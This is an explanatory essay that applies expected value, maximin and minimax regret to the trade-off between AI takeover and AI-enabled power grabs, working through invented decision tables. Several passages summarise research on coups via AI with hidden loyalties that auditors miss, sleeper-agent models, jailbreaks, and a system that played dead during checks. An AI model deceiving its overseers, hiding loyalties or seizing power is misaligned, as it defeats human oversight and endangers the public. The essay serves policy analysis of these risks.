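# Minimax regret and robust decision-making when AI risks conflict

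## Why can reducing one AI risk raise another, and why is the choice hard?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when nobody can say how likely the possible outcomes are. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It is one of many methods for robust decision-making, which look for options that perform acceptably across many possible futures. Economists, engineers and policy analysts have worked on such methods for decades, often for problems such as water supply and climate adaptation.

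Some measures that make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to escape human control make it more likely that a few people will use AI to seize power, and some do the reverse. A government deciding whether to merge its leading AI companies into one project has to weigh these two possible catastrophes against each other, and experts don't agree on how likely either one is.

### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

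Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One source of it is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding desired behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that the rewards only stand in for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them. Trainers also see what a system does but not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour in use. In the extreme case, an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. The usual argument for fearing a takeover is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system far more capable than people would have reason to acquire them.

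In misuse, the system does what somebody asks, and the harm comes from the request. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes malicious use as powerful or malicious actors using AI for their chosen ends. A common method is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. A user who finds one might get help with a chemical or biological weapon.

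Power concentration means that a small group gains extreme and lasting power through its control of AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, proposes a definition with three parts: AI lets the group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. A power grab is the act by which a person or small group seizes such power, and it is also misuse on the largest scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that anyone who argues that concentration leads to catastrophe has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

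### How AI could enable a coup

Research on coups offers one such explanation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains that a small part of the army can be enough to carry out a coup because military coups work largely through expectations. The plotters seize a radio station and a few key buildings, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that each unit believes the others have already gone along. The new rulers still need the rest of society to cooperate, and in Ghana widespread discontent eventually pushed a military regime to hand power back.

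In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. In one scenario, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first if they conflict. Second, the loyalty could be secret. For example, a chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations that eventually run military equipment. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Exclusive access would also make the other two routes easier, since outside auditors with weaker AI might never find a well-hidden loyalty.

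The scenarios are illustrations, and they assume AI well beyond what existed when the three wrote. The most direct evidence the three offer is that researchers have experimentally built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a trained behaviour until a trigger appears. A successful coup of this kind might last. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that rulers could use their AI advantage to secure the regime.

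### Why the remedies conflict

A government that fears misalignment most might try to slow the race to build the most capable AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that this race leaves less time for alignment and draws money and staff away from safety research. Restricting development to a few tightly controlled developers may slow it. Forethought accepts that centralising could also allow more spending on safety and better protection against theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. But centralising also gives the people in charge capabilities that nobody else has, and removes the rivals who might have checked their systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly meant to hold off a foreign dictatorship could empower dictators at home.

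Wide access has the opposite effects. Many actors with comparable AI can keep one another in check, but more developers have reason to race and more people gain dangerous capabilities. The size of these effects is the main issue in the disputes over a single project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work, and over limits on access to the most capable models. *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, grants that the risks are real but draws a warning from the McCarthy era, when there were also real Soviet spies and the loss of freedom still came to seem not worth it.

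The technical work involves a similar conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from the dilemma that a misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one does what its operators want, and some operators may want to dominate everyone else. Nobody could steer an AGI through the many steps of a plan to take over a country unless it were fairly well aligned.

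Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung single out two families of existing techniques that they think raise the risk of misuse. The first is learning from feedback, in which people or another model rate a model's answers, and the ratings shape its behaviour. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more dangerous in the wrong hands, because it will give better answers to harmful questions whenever the harmlessness training fails. Harmlessness training fails often, since users keep finding jailbreaks and a small amount of further training can undo it. The second family is representation engineering, which alters a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. This method can make a model more or less honest.

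The access a technique requires determines who can exploit it. Anyone who can type a prompt can try a jailbreak. Retraining requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which normally only its developers have. The developers are therefore the most straightforward worry. They could use the same tools to replace a system's goals with their own, or a government could force them to change the system's goals.

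This argument is mostly inferred from how the techniques work, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. The evidence they cite on present harm is mixed. Two studies from 2024 found no significant difference between biological attack plans made by people with a language model and by people with only the internet, while company reports from 2025 suggested that newer models were more useful for such work.

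They also don't think the conflict is inevitable. Simon Friederich had argued that it follows from what alignment means, since a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. They reply that developers can align a system with a larger or smaller group, and if the group includes everyone with a moral claim, there is nobody outside it for the system to disregard. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over but not obedient enough to serve a would-be dictator. Conversely, a little alignment might barely reduce the takeover risk yet allow one catastrophic act of misuse. Whether a given technique trades one risk for the other is therefore an empirical question, and they think some influential techniques now in use probably do.

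They are more hopeful about measures that should lower both risks, which they call uniform improvements. Their examples include easing the race between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They also favour technical research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. Publishing model weights is a harder case. It helps independent safety researchers and keeps powerful AI from being owned by only a few, but it also lets more people misuse a model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs it safely.

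The trade-off between misalignment and coups is complicated in two ways. A coup could still happen if alignment fails, because plotters could unknowingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought suggests that such a coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power for themselves. Even within alignment research, a single measure can reduce some risks and increase others. Jha and colleagues give the example of training models to make fewer factual errors, which makes them more reliable for ordinary users but would also make a misaligned system more competent.

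### Known odds, disputed odds and deep uncertainty

Decision theory typically breaks such a problem into options, states and outcomes. An option is something the decision-maker can do. A state is one way the world might turn out, which the decision-maker cannot choose. An outcome is what results from a given option in a given state. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates this with roulette. The options are the bets, the states are the slots where the ball may land, and each pairing of bet and slot has an outcome. On a fair wheel with 37 slots, the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing in each. Players cannot know where the ball will land, but they have no reason to disagree about the odds.

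Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the states or the effects of the options. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote a reference work that describes people who can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Helgeson notes that some writers extend the term to disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes would be. Such disagreement also matters for AI risk, since people may differ over whether a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction.

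The odds of the AI risks are disputed in this way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing those of others. If organisations and governments take no further measures, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was 18% for power centralisation (95% interval 12% to 25%) and about 17% for misalignment. With practical safeguards, the averages fell to 11% and 9%. In both scenarios, the estimates are too close for a government to tell which risk is larger.

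The figures are also a poor guide to the extreme cases. A catastrophe in the study could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far less than a permanent takeover. The study also counted the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as power centralisation. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the averages come from different groups. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

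Some of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who held that AI systems are tools without a will, so any danger to civilisation must come from the people using them. Others thought that human misuse adds to the danger from autonomous systems. More data on present models may not settle that argument soon.

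### An invented example

A small table with invented numbers can show the problem. Suppose a government has three options. Under *Centralise*, a few tightly controlled developers build AI. Under *Disperse*, many developers build it and access is spread widely. Under *Mix*, many developers build it, but all must follow shared safety rules. Each outcome has a score from 0, for the worst future, to 100, for the best.

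| Option | If alignment is hard | If a power grab is the main danger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centralise | 70 | 10 |
| Disperse | 20 | 60 |
| Mix | 45 | 45 |

If alignment is hard, developers in a hurry are likely to lose control of what they build. Centralise does well in this state because it slows them down, and Disperse does badly. In the other state, alignment is manageable, but ambitious people have access to the AI systems and face weak checks. Centralise then helps those people take power, while Disperse leaves them with capable rivals. Mix does less well than the best policy in each state, but it avoids the worst result in both.

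Both states describe conditions that the government's choice does not affect. Had one of them been "a power grab succeeds", its probability would have depended on the option chosen, and decision theorists commonly advise keeping options and states independent. Using only two states, however, groups very different conditions together. Helgeson discusses a case in which analysts of Boston's reservoirs divided all combinations of temperature and rainfall into those in which the system would meet demand with 95% reliability and those in which it would not. The division was easy to use, but each half covered a wide range of conditions. Similarly, "alignment is hard" covers everything from a problem that causes a serious delay to one that nobody can solve.

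Sometimes the government can use a table like this to choose without probabilities. One option dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose an adviser proposed a version of Centralise without outside auditors, scoring 70 and 5. Centralise would dominate it, so the government could reject it however likely it thought each state was.

None of the three options in the table dominates another. If alignment is hard, Centralise scores 25 points more than Mix and 50 more than Disperse. If a power grab is the main danger, Disperse scores 15 more than Mix and 50 more than Centralise. An improvement in auditing that raised Mix to 50 in both states would produce a version that dominates the old one, and cost would be the only reason to object to it. But the new Mix would still not dominate Centralise or Disperse. A minister convinced that alignment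 is hard would still prefer Centralise, and a colleague who mainly feared a power grab would still prefer Disperse.

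## How far does expected value get with conflicting AI risks?

The minister who thinks alignment is hard and the colleague who fears a power grab could try to settle the matter with expected value, the standard rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. An option's expected value is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and the rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value.

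### Thresholds in the main example

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. The main example has only two states, so the probability that a power grab is the main danger is 1 − p. Centralise scores 70 if alignment is hard and 10 if it isn't, which gives an expected value of 70p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 60p. The same calculation for Disperse gives 60 − 40p. Mix scores 45 in both states, so its expected value is 45 whatever p is.

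Disperse and Mix tie when 60 − 40p = 45, at p = 0.375. Mix and Centralise tie when 10 + 60p = 45, at about p = 0.583. Disperse is therefore best below 0.375, Mix between 0.375 and 0.583, and Centralise above 0.583.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Centralise | Disperse | Mix | Best option |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 22 | 52 | 45 | Disperse |
| 0.40 | 34 | 44 | 45 | Mix |
| 0.55 | 43 | 38 | 45 | Mix |
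| 0.80 | 58 | 28 | 45 | Centralise |

The two ministers can agree on a policy without agreeing on p. If one believes 0.40 and the other 0.55, both should choose Mix. Small errors near a threshold also make little difference. At p = 0.35, for example, Disperse beats Mix by a single point. But if one minister believes 0.20 and the other 0.80, the calculation doesn't resolve their disagreement.

The scores matter as much as the odds. If Mix scored 40 in both states instead of 45, it would at best tie with the other two, and only at p = 0.5. If it scored 50, it would be best from 0.25 to 0.667. Reasonable officials could easily differ by five points, especially since the scores do more than rank the outcomes. A score of 45 means that the government would be just as content with that outcome as with a gamble offering a 45% chance of the best future and a 55% chance of the worst. Few people could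 make that comparison about the future of humanity with much confidence.

### A break-even rule

Officials usually have to judge a single proposal without a full table of options and states. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of an AI takeover by m percentage points but raises the chance of a power grab by c percentage points. Let w be how bad a power grab is relative to an AI takeover, so w = 0.5 means half as bad. If a takeover counts as 1 unit of harm, the measure removes m points of expected harm and adds wc points. It is worthwhile when m is greater than wc, or equivalently when w is less than m/c.

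A measure with m = 4 and c = 6 breaks even at w = 4/6, or about 0.67. Someone who thinks a power grab is half as bad as a takeover should support the measure, since it removes 4 points of harm and adds 3, but someone who thinks they are equally bad should oppose it, since it adds 6. These two people could disagree about the policy even if they agreed on every probability.

By the same rule, a measure that cuts the chance of a power grab by c points and raises the chance of a takeover by m points is worthwhile when wc > m. If a measure lowers both risks, like the uniform improvements that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour, w makes no difference and only the cost can count against it. If the original measure has a cost of k, in the same units of harm, it is worthwhile when m > wc + k.

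The rule uses only the changes in takeover and power-grab risk, not their present levels, but in practice the changes often depend on those levels. A measure that prevents two in five takeovers has m = 4 if the takeover risk is 10%, but m = 0.4 if it is 1%. Suppose c depends on the power-grab risk in the same way, and analysts who estimate m = 4 and c = 6 have overestimated both risks tenfold. The true values are then m = 0.4 and c = 0.6, and the break-even value of w is still 0.67. However, k does not shrink with the risks. With w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the net gain is 0.5 points using the inflated figures, but the true figures give a net loss of 0.4. The overall level of AI risk therefore matters more for deciding what to spend, or which freedoms to restrict, than for trading one AI risk against the other.

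Economists have mostly studied the simpler case of a single risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth against the chance of catastrophe after an AI takeover. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might decline to develop the technology if the risk could not be reduced to zero. The planner accepts the risk only if the model assumes that growth can raise people's wellbeing at any given moment without limit, and even then would pay a lot to reduce it.

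Growiec and Prettner leave deliberate misuse out of their model and note that including it would increase the total risk further. The added risk strengthens their case for alignment research as long as the research doesn't help a would-be dictator. Counting misuse can weaken the case for a measure that raises the chance of a power grab, because wc is no longer zero.

### How bad is a power grab compared with a takeover?

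An online discussion of Forethought's report on coups shows how much can depend on w. One commenter supposed that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, losing 10% of the future's value rather than nearly all of it. The commenter concluded that a human takeover might then be good news, because whoever seized power would end the race between developers, which causes most of the danger from misaligned AI.

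The break-even rule reproduces this argument. Let q be the chance of an AI takeover if nobody seizes power first, and suppose that human takeovers replace good and bad futures in proportion. Each extra percentage point of human takeover then removes q points of AI takeover but does as much harm as w points of AI takeover. The exchange is worthwhile whenever q is greater than w. With w = 0.1, anyone who puts q above 10% should welcome the exchange.

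Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, agreed that a successful coup would lower the remaining risk of AI takeover but disputed by how much. Plotters have to trust their AI systems with power, and they can't easily use other people to check those systems, because most people oppose the plan. If the systems do hand power to the plotters, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely in any case. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

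For example, suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% overall but only 5% in the circumstances in which a coup could succeed. An extra percentage point of human takeover then prevents only 0.05 points of AI takeover. If w = 0.1, that extra point does as much harm as 0.1 points of AI takeover, so the trade is harmful on net. Using the overall 20% would have made it look beneficial, because the extra point would appear to prevent 0.2 points of AI takeover.

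Finnveden conceded that a close international race would weaken the claim that a coup makes a later AI takeover less likely. He also raised a problem of definition. If the plotters' AI systems later seize power for themselves, as Forethought suggested they might, the coup is only an early stage of an AI takeover, and nobody should give it a weight of 0.1.

Finnveden accepted that anyone who believes w is as low as 0.1 has to check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. By the break-even rule, a measure that cuts the chance of a coup by 10 percentage points stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than 1 percentage point. He thought both risks would fall if fear of coups led a government to insist on alignment audits, but that other measures could raise the risk of AI takeover.

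Another participant replied that reducing the risk of a power grab does not typically raise the risk of an AI takeover. Plotters might train AI systems to hide their loyalties from auditors, or carry out plans that only an AI adviser had examined, and misaligned systems could exploit both. Fear of domination by a rival also gives every developer more reason to race. On this view, audits, protection against tampering with model weights, and clear rules for military AI should reduce both dangers. The participant guessed that a single centralised project would be an exception, raising the risk of a power grab while lowering the risk from misalignment. Nobody in the exchange had measured any of these effects, but the exception matters because the main example describes that choice.

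Some people put w above 1. Davidson leans towards that view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can watch AI systems closely in training and reward them for being kind and honest. People who seize absolute power are also likely to be worse than average, and some are vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might make.

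Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, so the comparison with dictators should use systems that turned out badly. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, with relatively little training in decency. He replies that a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make a system accept human control, and that the system might still have absorbed fairly good values. All this relies on extrapolating from chatbots to much more capable systems, and Davidson presents it as a leaning. Even a leaning is enough to make the choice uncertain, because the measure with m = 4 and c = 6 has a net benefit of 3.4 points if w is 0.1 and a net harm of 3.2 points if w is 1.2.

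### What the expert estimates measure

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is an obvious source for the probabilities. It used the Delphi method, which surveys experts anonymously over repeated rounds. Panel members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once without new safeguards and once with them.

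The safeguards lowered the average chance of a catastrophe by 8 points for misalignment and by 7 for power centralisation. Since both risks fell, the safeguards the experts had in mind pass the break-even rule for any w. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about a measure that lowers one risk and raises the other. They deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The survey therefore gives no estimate of c for a policy like Centralise.

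The averages can't supply p either. p and 1 − p are the probabilities of two rival accounts of the world, exactly one of which is true, whereas the two catastrophes in the survey could both happen or both fail to happen. Without safeguards, the averages are about 17% for misalignment and 18% for power centralisation. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 0.49, but this is not an estimate of p, so it doesn't show that the government should choose Mix.

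The survey's category of power centralisation is also a poor match for a power grab. Its scale classes an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic, and reserves the top level for a global collapse of democracy or a lasting authoritarian lock-in. A coup in one country might therefore not count towards the 18%. Some experts were thinking about markets, including one who justified a rating by noting that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500 share index. Saeri and colleagues also concede that an authoritarian lock-in might belong with catastrophes that kill over 100 million people, though their scale places it with those that kill over a million. The scale therefore includes an unstated judgement about w.

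The panel members were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournaments in which forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of that gap arises because the tournaments counted only disasters with far more deaths. The panel also disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and Saeri and colleagues point out that there are no historical frequencies for misalignment or power centralisation on which to base an estimate.

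### Are such probabilities usable at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on numbers like these. They argue that a legitimate state owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, so a forecaster whose probability supports a restriction must be able to justify that probability to a sceptic. They identify three ways to do this and argue that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

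One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

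Another way is to calculate the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. The estimate at the experts' 75th percentile was at least 100 times the estimate at the forecasters' 25th percentile.

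A good record on other questions cannot show whose estimate of a rare risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point on each. This difference is so small that a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

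The argument is weaker against estimates of power grabs. Past coups provide some kind of reference class, although they are a less reliable guide if AI can replace soldiers and officials.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that forecasters can find precedents for the parts of an AI catastrophe even if the whole has none. He divides the event into three steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, it turns out to be misaligned, and humanity dies out as a result. Programs that surpass people at chess and Go bear on the first step. For misalignment, he mentions a system that learned to pretend to be inactive while researchers were checking it. For extinction, he points to what invasive species and humans have done to other animals. A forecaster estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and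 multiplies the three probabilities.

Suppose one forecaster gives the three steps probabilities of 80%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 12%, and another gives 50%, 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.25%. Tokson's method shows where they differ, which is a real improvement on comparing two unexplained totals, but it doesn't settle who is right. The system that played dead shows that misalignment happens, but not how often it would survive in a far more capable system after years of effort to remove it. The first step is probably the least doubtful of the three by now, because Growiec and Prettner report that some prominent figures think AI has already matched human abilities in general.

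Multiplying uncertain numbers also produces averages that Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, describes as misleading. Suppose that each of the three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 2% or 80%, independently of the others. Each step then averages 41%, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 6.9%. But the true risk is below 1.3% in seven of the eight possible combinations and 51% in the other. A government that has to decide now and accepts expected value should still use 6.9%, because the 51% case is a good reason to pay for protection. Knowing the spread is more useful to a government that can wait and find out which combination it faces.

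Refusing to give numbers doesn't remove judgements of likelihood either. Narayanan and Kapoor advise against restricting AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander, commenting on their essay, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities but are describing what they see as the median outcome, which is itself a claim about probability. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for unique events in policy, though as an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus she has an interest in the question.

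Tokson is also right that governments regularly act on risks they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. For such cases he recommends maximin, which uses no probabilities. But his defence of rough estimates works best when nearly all of them support the same policy, and they may not when risks conflict.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that both sides face a difficulty, because a policy-maker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk and can't learn this from a forecast of the total. Tokson's three steps can help, because an analyst can ask which step the measure affects. Suppose a measure reduces the chance of misalignment by a third. For the forecaster who started at 12%, the risk falls to 8%, so m = 4. For the one who started at 0.25%, it falls by only 0.08 percentage points. If both accept that the measure raises the chance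 of a power grab by 6 points, the break-even value of w is 0.67 for the first and about 0.014 for the second. Even if they agree that a power grab is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the first should support the measure and the second should oppose it. The precedents Tokson cites are too loose to show which of them has the better estimate.

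## What do maximin and minimax regret recommend?

A government that can't establish p, the probability that alignment is hard, still has to choose a policy. Maximin and minimax regret let it choose using only the scores in the decision table.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book on statistical decisions. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Leonard Savage criticised maximin as too pessimistic in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Savage suggested comparing each outcome with the best one available in the same state of the world. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also credit Jürg Niehans with this idea.

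The gap between the two outcomes is the option's regret. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the term "loss", because "regret" sounds like an emotion and suggests that people will eventually find out what they missed. Under this definition, a government can have a large regret without ever finding out.

Let u(a, s) be the score of option a in state s. Maximin picks the option with the largest minimum score across states, minₛ u(a, s). The regret of option a in state s is r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s), the difference between the best score any available option gets in that state and the score of a. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret across states, maxₛ r(a, s).

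In the main example, Centralise has the best score, 70, if alignment is hard. Disperse scores 20 in that state, so its regret is 50. If a power grab is the main danger, Disperse has the best score, 60, and Centralise's regret is also 50.

| Option | Lowest score | Regret if alignment is hard | Regret if a power grab is the main danger | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Centralise | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
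| Disperse | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mix | 45 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Both rules recommend Mix, because it has the highest minimum score and the smallest maximum regret. Mix has the highest expected value only when p is between 0.375 and 0.583. The two ministers who disagreed about p could both accept either rule's calculation, as long as they agreed on the scores.

### When the two rules disagree

Suppose developers reject shared safety rules and the courts block centralisation. The government can now only choose Disperse or halt development. A halt scores 25 in both states, because it prevents both catastrophes but gives up most of what AI could offer.

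Maximin picks the halt, since its worst score is 25 and Disperse's is 20. Minimax regret picks Disperse, because Disperse does 5 points worse than the halt if alignment is hard, but the halt does 35 points worse than Disperse if a power grab is the main danger. Maximin gives up 35 points in the power-grab state to gain 5 in the other, and it would still pick the halt if Disperse scored 100 instead of 60 in the power-grab state. The halt has the higher expected value only if p is above 0.875.

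If those 5 points could be the difference between survival and extinction, as a defender of maximin might reply, the scores should be further apart. A wide enough gap would make minimax regret recommend the halt too.

Savage had a more damaging criticism of maximin. He imagined someone about to climb a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit, whether or not it was sound. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Maximin recommends replacing the ladder, and no amount of testing can change that unless the tests are perfect. Savage thought this made the rule untenable for statistics.

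The halt has the same problem. Suppose researchers had a test that correctly reported whether alignment was hard 99% of the time, whether it was hard or not. The government could plan to halt if the test indicated that alignment was hard and choose Disperse otherwise. If alignment is hard, this plan scores 24.95 on average, because the test misses the problem 1% of the time. Halting regardless scores 25, so a government using maximin would halt whatever the test showed. The plan's largest regret is only 0.35, so a government using minimax regret would follow the test. Nobody has a test this accurate for highly capable AI, and a government using maximin would have little reason to fund one because it would ignore the result.

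A simulation in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) also slightly favours minimax regret. Each problem had three options and two equally likely states, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for the worst-case rule and 0.329 for minimax regret. Real policy problems, however, don't have random costs.

### Maximin and AI regulation

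Tokson uses maximin to defend regulating AI before anyone can quantify its dangers. He argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, officials should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In September 2024, he described California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that month.

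Tokson's argument still uses probabilities to show that the risk is nontrivial. He cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. He then applies maximin, which gives the same recommendation whether the true figure is 10% or 60%.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce wellbeing. He allows four exceptions. In two, the worst case is reasonably likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might justify preventing it anyway, so maximin adds little. The third is a distribution with a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones. The fourth is uncertainty so deep that nobody can assign probabilities, which is the case Tokson has in mind.

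Even with fat tails or deep uncertainty, Sunstein sees a problem with maximin if removing the danger would be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains. A new technology may offer what he calls "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability, and maximin gives them no weight. Tokson partly agrees, accepting that regulation might be unjustified if officials estimate that the uncertain benefits it would prevent outweigh the uncertain harms. Officials would need a rule other than maximin to make that comparison.

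The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to defend his principles of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes if they chose another option. Decisions about AI may not meet the condition about gains if AI could bring large advances in medicine or end widespread poverty. The condition about intolerable outcomes is also a problem, because it assumes that at least one option is safe.

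When AI risks conflict, there may be no safe option. Tokson supposes that regulation has a better worst case than inaction, but if the regulation takes the form of Centralise, its worst case is a permanent dictatorship. Without Mix, the main example has only Centralise, with a worst score of 10, and Disperse, with a worst score of 20. Maximin picks Disperse because the scores make a power grab slightly worse than an AI takeover, which is the view Davidson leans towards. Someone who ranked the two catastrophes the other way could swap the 10 and the 20, and maximin would pick Centralise. If the catastrophes were equally bad, maximin would not favour either option. Minimax regret doesn't separate the two options, since both have a largest regret of 50.

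A single hopeless state can also determine what maximin recommends, as Anderson and Zachary point out. Suppose analysts add a state in which nobody can align advanced AI and every policy ends badly, with 3 points for Centralise, 1 for Disperse and 2 for Mix. Maximin then recommends Centralise instead of Mix. Compared with Mix, Centralise scores one point more in the hopeless state, where policy hardly matters, but 35 points less if a power grab is the main danger. Minimax regret still recommends Mix, because the regrets in the hopeless state are only 0, 2 and 1.

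### Why no rule is uniquely best

The economists Dominitz and Manski discuss these rules in a paper where they doubt that AI is on course to outperform people at decisions with missing data. In their account, the decision-maker first discards any option that another dominates, a step almost every researcher accepts, and then chooses among the rest. They say there is no "singularly optimal" way to make that choice, only reasonable ones.

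If neither of two options dominates the other, each does better in at least one state. A critic of any choice can therefore name a state in which another option would have been better. To choose, a decision-maker has to decide how much each state should count. Expected value weights the states by probability. Maximin counts only the state in which an option does worst, and minimax regret counts only the state in which it falls furthest behind the best option for that state. A decision-maker cannot tell from the scores which of these rules is right.

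Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because an option's largest regret is the furthest it can fall short of the best available choice. A government that picks Mix will never end up more than 25 points below the best it could have done.

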